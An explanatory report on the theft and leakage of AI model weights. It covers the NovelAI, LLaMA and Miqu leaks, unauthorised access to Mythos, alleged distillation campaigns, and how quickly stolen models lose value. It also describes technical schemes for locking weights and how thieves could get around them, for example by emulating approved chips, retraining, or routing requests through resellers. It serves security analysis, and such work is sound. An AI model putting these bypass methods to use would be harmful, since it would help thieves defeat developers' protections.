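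Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can also reveal some of the "algorithmic insights" behind a model, meaning techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a new architecture or a better way to select training data. These insights can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

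Banerjee is more sceptical and argues that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count architecture among the insights worth protecting. The file can show a thief something about how a model's layers fit together, but probably much less about how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed. Banerjee makes one exception for models trained on internal company documents, since a thief might learn trade secrets by questioning the model.

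An insight is harder to exploit than a finished model, because the thief needs enough computing power, data and skilled staff to train a model with it. A thief who has these can use the same insight in several generations of models. The developer can't recall an insight either. Even if the developer deleted every stolen file, the thief's engineers would still know what they had learned, and some important insights are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The thief's advantage would last until other developers discovered the same technique or a better one replaced it, which can take weeks to years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

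## What happened when model weights leaked?

Between October 2022 and January 2024, the weights of three well-known models leaked onto the Internet: an image generator from NovelAI, a family of language models from Meta, and a language model from the French company Mistral. Copies spread within days, and none of the companies regained control of the leaked weights, though Mistral made little effort to. These leaks are the best available test of the premise that an owner can't find and delete every copy.

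### NovelAI's image generator

NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, and the source code and model weights soon appeared online as a public download. By the time NovelAI confirmed the breach, people were already running the image generator on their own computers for free.

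They could do this quickly because NovelAI had built its model by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on anime-style pictures. Hobbyists already had programs that ran Stable Diffusion, which needed only small changes to run the stolen version.

Hobbyists then began merging the stolen model with others. Merging two models of the same design means averaging their weights, position by position:

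θ(merged) = *α* × θ(A) + (1 − *α*) × θ(B)

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of model A goes in. If the stolen model's first two weights are 2 and 3, and another model's are 4 and 1, an equal merge has 3 and 2. The method works best when both models started from the same parent, as these had, because their weights are then still similar enough for the average to make sense.

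A merged model is a new file with a different digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file's contents, so a website that blocks the stolen file by its fingerprint will let the merged one through. After three equal merges with other models, only an eighth of each weight comes from the stolen model, but its style may still be visible in the pictures the merged model generates.

Anything V3, a popular anime model that appeared within weeks of the breach, is widely believed to descend from NovelAI's model. Many users think the same of most anime models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is hard to check because people who merge models often don't record which ones they used, which would also make it hard for NovelAI to decide which files to pursue. The company stayed in business and later sold newer image models.

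### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply for case-by-case approval and accept a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The leaker probably didn't need to break into anything, because Meta had already sent the weights to many people outside the company.

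LLaMA was a strong model for its time. On 20 tasks that gave the models few or no worked examples, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all of them and Google's larger PaLM on all but two.

The package contained four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they total about 236 gigabytes, which takes roughly half an hour to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The link used BitTorrent, which splits a file into small pieces that downloaders pass on to each other. More downloaders therefore mean more sources, and no central server holds the file. The link also contains a fingerprint that the software uses to check the pieces, so every complete copy is identical to the original.

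Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and there Meta had someone to write to. It filed takedown requests, including Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which it sent to GitHub on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. GitHub found that the page in question belonged to a network of more than 100 repositories, most of them users' copies of the same project. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403. (A repository might have held only a program for downloading the weights, so this is not a count of copies of LLaMA.)

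One letter could thus get hundreds of pages removed from a cooperative website, but Meta had no similar way to remove the BitTorrent copies, which CyberScoop found easy to download from various links. Meta told CyberScoop that it aimed to share models like LLaMA with researchers who could help evaluate them.

A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov made the leaked files more useful by publishing llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. It did this partly by quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. Using four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the smallest model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The program did not include the weights, so users had to supply them.

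University researchers took a similar approach with Vicuna, a chatbot they made by training LLaMA further. LLaMA's licence did not let them pass on Meta's weights, so at first they published only the differences between the two models' weights. If two of LLaMA's weights were 2 and 3 and Vicuna's were 2.5 and 2, the published file contained 0.5 and −1. Only people who had LLaMA could use the file, by adding the differences to LLaMA's weights to get Vicuna's. This would have limited Vicuna to people Meta had approved, but after the leak people could get LLaMA without Meta's approval.

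In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download and use commercially. Most people then had little reason to use the leaked files, though the old copies still worked. People still use the llama.cpp software, which now runs many other companies' models.

### Mistral's "Miqu"

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. People guessed that it came from Mistral, and some suspected the company of leaking it on purpose. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had given the model to a few selected customers before it had a finished product to sell. Even perfect security at Mistral would not have prevented the leak, because a customer's employee had the file.

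The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded so that each took fewer bits to store. With 70 billion weights, the model would take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 44 at five bits. Nobody can recover the information lost in rounding from the smaller file, so the thief did not have an exact copy of the model Mistral trained.

The leaked model, Miqu, was a compressed copy but still performed well. In most early tests by users, it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, according to The Decoder. In some it outperformed Mistral Medium, which the company sold, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. These were quick tests by enthusiasts and may have overstated the model's quality, but they suggest that a thief with limited storage or bandwidth could take a compressed copy and lose little of the value. Defenders would then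 be less able to rely on file size to make theft conspicuous.

Mensch also said the copy was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark of its origin. A watermark can help an owner prove where a leaked file came from, and the risk of being traced may deter some employees, but the watermark doesn't stop the model from running.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, and the company did not ask Hugging Face to remove the file. Users then merged Miqu with other models, and one of the results, Midnight Miqu, became popular for writing fiction. Mistral's tolerance is understandable, since the model was old and the company was used to giving models away. But because of it, the Miqu case doesn't show how well a determined attempt at removal would work.

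### Would a secret theft look like this?

All three leaks were public, and the people who posted the files wanted others to have them. A government that stole a leading model would more likely want to keep it secret, because posting it would give the model to rivals and alert the developer, who could then fix the security hole the thief used. If the model stayed secret, there would be no web page to take down and no downloads to count.

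The leaked models were also smaller and far weaker than today's. Miqu could run on a well-equipped hobbyist's computer, whereas a model of several terabytes needs a rack of expensive chips. A leading model posted publicly might therefore attract fewer casual users than LLaMA did, but companies and governments could still run it.

Software is another reason to be cautious about generalizing from these leaks. Stable Diffusion's code was public before the NovelAI breach, Meta had published code for running LLaMA, and existing programs could load Miqu because Mistral had built it on Llama 2. People who downloaded the leaked weights had almost no engineering to do, unlike someone who steals a closed model with an unusual design.

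These cases are good evidence of how copies multiply once a model is public, but much weaker evidence of how a state would use a stolen model or how often such thefts happen.

As of 5 December 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had publicly confirmed a theft of its leading models' weights. The known cases of AI espionage do not involve such a theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Those secrets concerned the chips and software of Google's data centres. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood treated distillation as a method already in use and warned separately of methods that the Chinese Communist Party might use in future.

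The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that a state had secretly stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have had a 30% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

The inputs are invented, but the result would be similar for any kind of theft that usually stays hidden. Microsoft, for example, learned that its signing key had been misused only when a customer told it.

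### Mythos: access without the weights

In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment, but the weights did not leak. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access. Bloomberg revealed the unauthorised use on 21 April, after the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks.

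Anthropic's statement, as The Next Web quoted it, referred to "a report" of the access. The company may therefore have learned of the problem from journalists, but the wording is unclear.

This fits the formula for the exposure window of a stolen key. The window was at least 14 days, and nearly all of the delay was in detection. Once Anthropic had identified the route, it could close the route without finding the users or their computers. None of the April reports gives the date the access ended.

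A model with strong hacking abilities can find flaws in software, and a user who has written down a flaw still has it after losing the account. The group did not use Mythos for cybersecurity, according to a Reuters story in Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). If that is right, the harm was small. If the group had copied the weights, Anthropic would have had to rely on their good intentions indefinitely.

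### Distillation: collecting the answers

The September 2026 dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also began with access to models on American servers. Here the answers were the point. The imitator sends many questions *x* to the original model, whose weights are θ, and stores each answer *y* = *f*(θ, *x*). It then adjusts its own model's weights φ until

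*g*(φ, *x*) ≈ *y*

for the stored pairs, where *g* is the imitator's model. The original weights θ play no part in this second stage, and nor does the developer's server, which is why closing the imitator's accounts doesn't stop it from using the pairs it already has.

In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also alleged that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

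The agencies' description shows why even the first step, closing accounts, is difficult. The companies allegedly spread requests across the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. They also bought access through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer's software might produce in a few days, so each account on its own could look ordinary. This helps explain why the agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

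The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which would make the collected data less valuable. Unlike closing an account, this keeps working after the answers have left the developer's servers. But a developer that suspects the wrong customer will give that customer worse answers. The accused companies allegedly test the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures.

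#### The replies

China's government rejected the accusations the next day. The commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). ABC News reported that four of the six companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI) did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

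The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate, but disagree about whether these companies did it without permission and on what scale. The commerce ministry's comparison is weak on permission, because Chinese developers have published many of their models for anyone to download, while the American agencies object to customers evading restrictions on closed models. This distinction is slightly less clear because the agencies' list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without an account.

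Moonshot had faced a similar accusation in July, when the White House official Michael Kratsios said it had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that building a leading model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

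Xia's timeline is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is less persuasive against the idea that those answers played a smaller role, because a developer can train a nearly finished model on new examples in days. The agencies also allege that Moonshot had been collecting answers from earlier Claude models since mid-2025.

Some of the agencies' dates are wrong or at least confusing. They write that DeepSeek gathered data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and their list of sources includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't refute the broader charge, but it is a reason not to rely on every item in the list.

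If the broader charge is true, closing accounts can no longer take back the answers. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so whatever those models learned from Claude or GPT is also in copies that other people have downloaded.

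## Does releasing better models quickly make a stolen one worthless?

Model succession, replacing a model with a more capable one, is the closest thing a developer has to key rotation after its weights are stolen. Because AI models go out of date quickly, succession can make the stolen model less useful by comparison, but it can't stop the stolen weights from working.

New models currently replace old ones quickly. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, on 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026. Someone who copied Opus 4.7 on its first day would have been three versions behind 159 days later. But a new version isn't always better at everything. Maier notes that users found Opus 4.7 worse than the version before it, and complained that Opus 5 rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs.

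### Lead, gain and danger

Whether a stolen model has lost its value depends on what the thief wants it for. A company that plans to compete with the owner has to consider how much better the owner's best model is than the stolen copy. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that a small advantage can be very valuable in direct contests such as financial trading or court cases. A copy only a few months old might be of little use in those contests.

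Other thieves can benefit even if the owner has a better model. The copy only has to be better than anything else they could use, such as a model of their own, an open-weight model or a paid account with a developer. Their gain is the difference between the copy and the best of these alternatives. A criminal gains almost nothing by using stolen weights for ordinary programming, because an account is cheap, but gains more by using them for help with an attack, because a developer may refuse the request and keep a record of it.

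Some harms need only a certain level of ability. A model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so after a better model comes out, unless the hospital improves its defences. The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls policies aimed at such harms "fixed-capability targets" and contrasts them with "frontier targets", which concern only the most advanced models at any given time. Releasing a better model changes which model is the most advanced, but doesn't make an older one less capable of harm.

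### A simple model

An illustrative model shows how these measures change after a theft. Suppose the best models improve by *g* points a month on some index of capability, and the best model the thief could otherwise use is always *L* months behind. The thief steals the owner's best model and doesn't improve it. After *t* months:

owner's lead = *g* × *t*

thief's gain = *g* × (*L* − *t*) until month *L*, and nothing after that

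The copy is dangerous if its capability is above some threshold *D*, regardless of *t*. The table shows the results in points for *g* = 1.

| Months since the theft | Owner's lead | Thief's gain if *L* = 8 | Thief's gain if *L* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

A thief who is further behind gains more at first and keeps gaining for longer. The total gain over time is *g* × *L*²/2, so tripling the lag from eight months to 24 makes the theft worth nine times as much, 288 instead of 32.

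Now suppose progress is twice as fast and the thief's alternatives are still eight months behind. The owner's lead after four months is 8 points instead of 4. But the thief's initial gain from the theft also doubles, from 8 points to 16, and it still takes eight months to disappear.

That calculation assumes that the alternatives speed up along with the owner. If they start *G* points behind the stolen copy and improve at their own rate of *h* points a month, the thief's gain after *t* months is *G* − *h* × *t*, which reaches zero after *G*/*h* months. The owner's speed doesn't appear in this formula, so releasing better models after the theft ends the gain sooner only if it also speeds up the alternatives, for instance because rivals learn from the new models.

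When Meta released Llama 2, it gave almost everyone a better alternative to the leaked LLaMA. But if the worry is that the stolen model is dangerous, giving everyone a better one increases the danger.

### How far behind are the alternatives?

Anyone with enough chips to run a stolen model can probably also run the best open-weight models, so *L* can't be much longer than the lag between those models and the leading closed ones. Several groups have measured this lag, and most of their estimates are between two and ten months.

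For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly, so a thief's gain may also end suddenly.

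The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, which suggests progress of about one point a month, whereas 8 points in four months suggests two. Real progress is less steady than the simple model assumes, and *g* = 1 is only a rough fit.

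The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. If so, the private benchmarks are more reliable, and eight months is a realistic value for *L*.

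The lag for hacking is somewhat longer than Epoch AI's overall average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer, shorter lag has broadly held since. On three simulated computer networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model released in June, five months before Kimi's weights came out.

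The lag might shrink further. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. It put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems optimistic, given AISI's finding that the gap in hacking ability has barely changed, and Mozilla has a long-standing commitment to open software.

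A lag of 24 months looks unlikely for general ability as long as companies keep publishing strong open-weight models. It could apply to a particular skill that open-weight models lack, or become more common if their main developers stopped releasing them. Stealing an unreleased model also adds to the lag. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief takes a model three months before its release, and open-weight models match it eight months after release, the thief's advantage over them lasts 11 months.

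### Training a model instead of stealing one

A thief might also catch up by training a model of its own, which gets cheaper every year. The finding by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months gives a rough estimate of how long this takes. If the thief has 1/*k* of the computing power that the owner used, then

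*L* = 8 × log₂(*k*) months

A thief with half the owner's computing power is eight months behind, and one with an eighth is 24 months behind. Better chips shorten this delay for a thief with a fixed budget. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, the two trends halve the cost of training about every six months, so a thief with an eighth of the owner's budget would catch up with the stolen model in 18 months.

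Pilz and colleagues give an example that roughly fits this pace. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match its performance for a tenth of that. But the formula assumes that the thief knows the latest methods, and developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A thief working from public research might take much longer.

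According to Pilz and colleagues, cheaper training lets more people afford a model of any given ability, which they call the access effect. It also lets the same money buy a better model, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Those spenders have also been spending more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training computation for leading models grows about fivefold a year, on top of a threefold gain from better algorithms. After a year, the owner can therefore train with the equivalent of about 15 times as much computing power, while a thief whose computing power stays the same gets only the threefold gain. That thief will eventually be able to train a model as good as the stolen one, but will fall further behind the owner's newest model.

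### What the owner's lead is good for

The best argument that newer models devalue a stolen one is that defenders can use them. Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that only the largest developer can achieve at first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. By then the largest developer has a better model, which could find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them.

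Recent tests suggest that a newer model can break into networks that an older one cannot. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every completed run, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. A company could use GPT-6 Astra to find and fix weaknesses in a similar network that a thief with a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol might never discover.

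Defenders also need time. Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparing involves much more than running better AI models, and could include training staff at power companies or planning how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI (2024)* similarly argues that adaptation is an essential complement to restricting what models can do.

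Theft shortens the time defenders have before others can use a new model's capabilities. Suppose open-weight models would match a new model after eight months, but someone steals it after two. Defenders then have only two months before the thief can use it, though they still have eight before everyone else can if the thief keeps it secret. A better model can't restore the lost six months, but it can help defenders work faster if they know about the theft or were already preparing.

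A better model doesn't always help defenders. Pilz and colleagues worry most about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for something harmful that a weaker model helped to design. Defenders may also need legal permission to let an AI system monitor private networks or messages. Better models are less of an advantage once a task is nearly solved. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so an old one is about as useful as a new one. The owner might still have an advantage then by running many more copies than the thief can.

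### Old models can still do harm

Zero Energy is an unusually hard target. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, which simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Many real organisations are probably more like that company than Zero Energy. A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would be as dangerous to them today as it would have been in April, even though newer models can do more.

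Software updates show how slowly defences can improve. When developers publish a repair, attackers can study it to find the original flaw, which stays open on every computer that has not installed the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the repairs reached users. Barry estimates that this model was six or seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The attacks depended on the delay in delivering the repairs, so the existence of a better model did not protect users who were still waiting for them.

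AISI also points out that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed about the same, while the hacking ability of both has risen considerably. In the simple model, *L* stays constant while the thief's alternatives pass one danger threshold after another. A stolen model may lose its advantage over those alternatives after eight months because by then everyone has access to the same dangerous ability.

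It is hard to tell whether defenders are keeping up. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a series of critical software flaws came to light that October. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs, and reports of strain among emergency responders seemed to Lambert like a sign that the system was working. The strain does show that people are responding, but not that they are repairing flaws faster than attackers can find them.

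### Using the copy to catch up

The simple model assumes that the thief leaves the stolen copy as it is, but a thief with enough chips and staff could train it further. If the thief can improve the copy as fast as it would have improved its own model, it keeps its full head start of *G* points indefinitely. This is an extreme case, since further training of an old model probably brings smaller and smaller improvements, but it shows that the gain could last longer than eight months.

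The copy could also help the thief do research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, using eight open-ended problems typical of work at leading AI companies. A separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, so that differences in programming ability would not affect the result. The best human expert on each problem used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to get the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an attempt by an expert.

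Suppose a thief is eight months behind, and such a model lets it progress 1.5 times as fast. Its own models then match the stolen copy after a little over five months instead of eight. Even if the thief then returns to its old speed, it stays nearly three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The copy would be out of date, but the thief's research with it would still be useful.

The effect may be smaller because the thief still needs computing power for the experiments, and anyone who can buy access to Opus 5.5 can get the same help without stealing anything. Stealing makes more difference if the developer has blocked the thief's accounts or has not yet released the model.

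Releasing better models also does more to reduce a stolen model's value in research than in some other areas. Sherburn found that the models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, the owner's newest model would be more than six times as efficient as the stolen copy after eight months. The trend is uncertain, because the models' final scores on the same problems showed no such acceleration. If the trend is real, the thief's research would speed up, but the owner's would speed up more. That would reassure an owner worried about competition, but a government would still have reason to worry about what the thief could eventually build.

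### Stealing the next model

A thief who still has access can steal the next model too. Suppose the alternatives are always eight months behind and the thief steals the newest model every six months. The copy is then never more than six months old, and the thief's gain averages 5 points instead of falling to zero. Releasing models faster doesn't help, because each release gives the thief a better model to steal.

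Short certificate lifetimes fail in the same way if the owner keeps using the old key. An AI developer has to find and close the route the thief used before a new model can give it a lead over the thief. This may be difficult, as it was for Microsoft after the theft of its signing key.

### The risks of hurrying

Releasing models faster also leaves less time to test them. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, developers may discover some dangerous abilities only after a model is widely available. At the pace of the Claude Opus releases, a developer has about two months between releases to finish and test the next model. Shortening this further in response to a theft would reduce the value of the stolen copy, but would put every user of the new model at greater risk.

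Faster progress also gives society more to prepare for in the same time. If open-weight models remain eight months behind while the best models improve twice as fast, defenders still have eight months to prepare for each new ability, but twice as many arrive in that time. Toner thinks preparation might not be enough if several new threats appeared within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Toner therefore supports modest delays before companies publish the weights of their most capable models, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that preparation can start sooner.

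Defenders can benefit from a model without its developer releasing it to everyone. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview let selected companies look for flaws in their software before most attackers had anything comparable. Limited access also makes it harder for rivals to collect answers for distillation and leaves more time for testing before a wider release. But limited access depends on every partner's security, which failed for Mythos Preview.

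## Can a stolen copy be made to stop working?

Stolen weights can't be revoked because a computer can run them without anyone's approval. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by making the file useless, before any theft, without something the owner still controls, such as a key, a particular chip or permission for each question. This can stop a thief who has only the file, but not one who also gets what is missing or copies the weights from a computer that has already unlocked them.

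Suppose the owner of the model with two weights, 2 and 3, adds the secret numbers 40 and −7 to them and stores only the results, 42 and −4. Given the input (1, 4), the thief's copy outputs 42×1 − 4×4 = 26 instead of 14. Anyone with the secret numbers can subtract them from the stored weights and get the right answer.

This owner has locked the model but can't revoke it, because a user who has learned 40 and −7 can keep using them. To cut someone off later, the owner must make the model depend on something the user has to keep requesting.

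### Encrypted weights on approved chips

A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved chips. The chip needs a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area whose memory the rest of the computer can't read, even if the thief is the administrator. The chip sends the developer a signed description of the software in this area. If the developer approves the software, it sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the sealed-off area.

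*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to distribute models without losing control of them, describes a stricter version. The sealed area checks a permission from the owner with every request, and decrypts the weights only if the permission is valid. The owner can therefore cut off a user at once by refusing further permissions, whereas a user whose chip needs a key only at startup can carry on until the next restart.

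Cheng and colleagues expect a moderate slowdown, mostly from moving data in and out of the sealed area. They thought large models could not use the method because suitable graphics chips were not on sale. That seems to have been wrong, since the chip comparison in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) lists Nvidia's H100 and H200 as having trusted execution environments.

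The method assumes that the thief can't break into the chip. The chip maker must have built the protection correctly and blocked side channels, which are indirect clues, such as timing, that can reveal secrets. If a thief extracted the private key that a chip uses to sign its descriptions, they could imitate the chip on an ordinary computer, and the developer would send that computer the key to the weights. The chip maker could then revoke the signing key, but the thief would still have the weights.

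Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this danger because no computer decrypts the weights. Calculations run directly on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. The user has to ask the owner to decrypt each answer, and the owner can refuse. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and 12 days.

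### Locking weights to a kind of chip

Clifford and colleagues looked for lighter ways to lock a model to an approved chip that don't need sealed hardware. They assumed the thief had the weights and the architecture but not the chip.

Their hard locks scramble the weights using a key derived from a physical property of the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it takes to do a series of additions, the pattern of tiny rounding errors in its arithmetic, or the random contents of its memory when it starts up. They tested the scrambling on ResNet18, an image-recognition model with about 11 million weights. Its accuracy was 95.4% with the right key, the same as before scrambling, and 10% with a wrong key, no better than guessing among the ten categories.

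Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds when the model loaded and did not slow the model down afterwards. Clifford and colleagues expect this time to grow in proportion to the number of weights. If so, unscrambling a model with a trillion weights would take roughly 8 to 70 hours of processor time, which many processors could share.

The clock count is a weak key because it has at most 2²⁰ (about a million) possible values. At 2.7 seconds each, one processor could try them all on the small model in about a month, and a thousand processors could do it in under an hour. Guessing would take much more computation for a large model, because the thief has to run the model to check each key. But the thief may not need to guess, because the count depends on the type of chip, and two different Nvidia products, the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, even gave the same count. A thief who buys an approved type of chip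 can unlock the model, and the study does not claim to prevent this. The start-up memory pattern can be unique to one chip and is far too long to guess, but using it requires firmware support that is still missing, according to a 2025 poster by Clifford and colleagues.

Soft locks let the model run anywhere but make it slower or less accurate on other chips. Models often run in a compressed form, with weights rounded or set to zero, and chips differ in which forms they handle efficiently. The owner trains the model to work in the approved chip's form and fail in another, by minimising

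loss(approved form) + *λ* × (*ε* − loss(other form))²

where the loss measures the model's errors. The first part keeps errors low in the approved form. The second pushes errors in the other form towards a high target, *ε*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. One model trained this way sorted pictures into 100 categories with 78% accuracy in the approved form and about 1% in the other. The method did badly when the two forms were different 8-bit formats. It cost the approved form about 40 percentage points of accuracy, and the other form did only six or seven points worse than that.

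A thief can get around a soft lock by imitating the approved chip in software. For OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, imitation took nearly twice as long as running on a chip with the right features, so a thief could largely make up for the slowdown by using twice as many chips. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy of some locked models. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they intend them to supplement encryption.

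Neither kind of lock lets the owner revoke a copy. The owner can lock the next version to a different chip, but the old file will keep working on the old chip.

### A secret patch in the picture

In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues lock a vision model so that it works properly only on pictures with a secret patch of pixels in one corner. They add a small detector to the model that responds strongly to the patch and hardly at all to ordinary pictures. They also set some of the model's weights to wrong values, which the detector's signal corrects when the patch is present.

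Suppose the correct number is 4, the owner replaces it with 90, and the patch produces a signal of 10. The owner gives that signal a weight of −8.6. With the patch, the model computes 90 − 8.6×10 = 4. Without the patch, the signal is zero and the number stays at 90. Deleting the detector doesn't help the thief, because the number would still be 90.

Sutton and colleagues tested the locks on several widely used models that classify pictures or find objects in them, the largest with about 140 million weights. Unlocked models performed close to the originals, and the extra computing was minimal. The researchers found that only mild attempts to hide the locks made them hard to detect and remove, but they were judging their own design, and a determined outsider might have more success at removing them.

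The owner can add a lock without retraining, so each customer can have a copy with a different patch. A patch that leaks from one customer doesn't unlock the others' copies. But it will always unlock that customer's copy, much as leaked player keys still unlock old Blu-ray discs. A thief who breaks into the customer's system may well find the copy and the patch together, since the customer's software has to add the patch to every picture.

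### Permission for every answer

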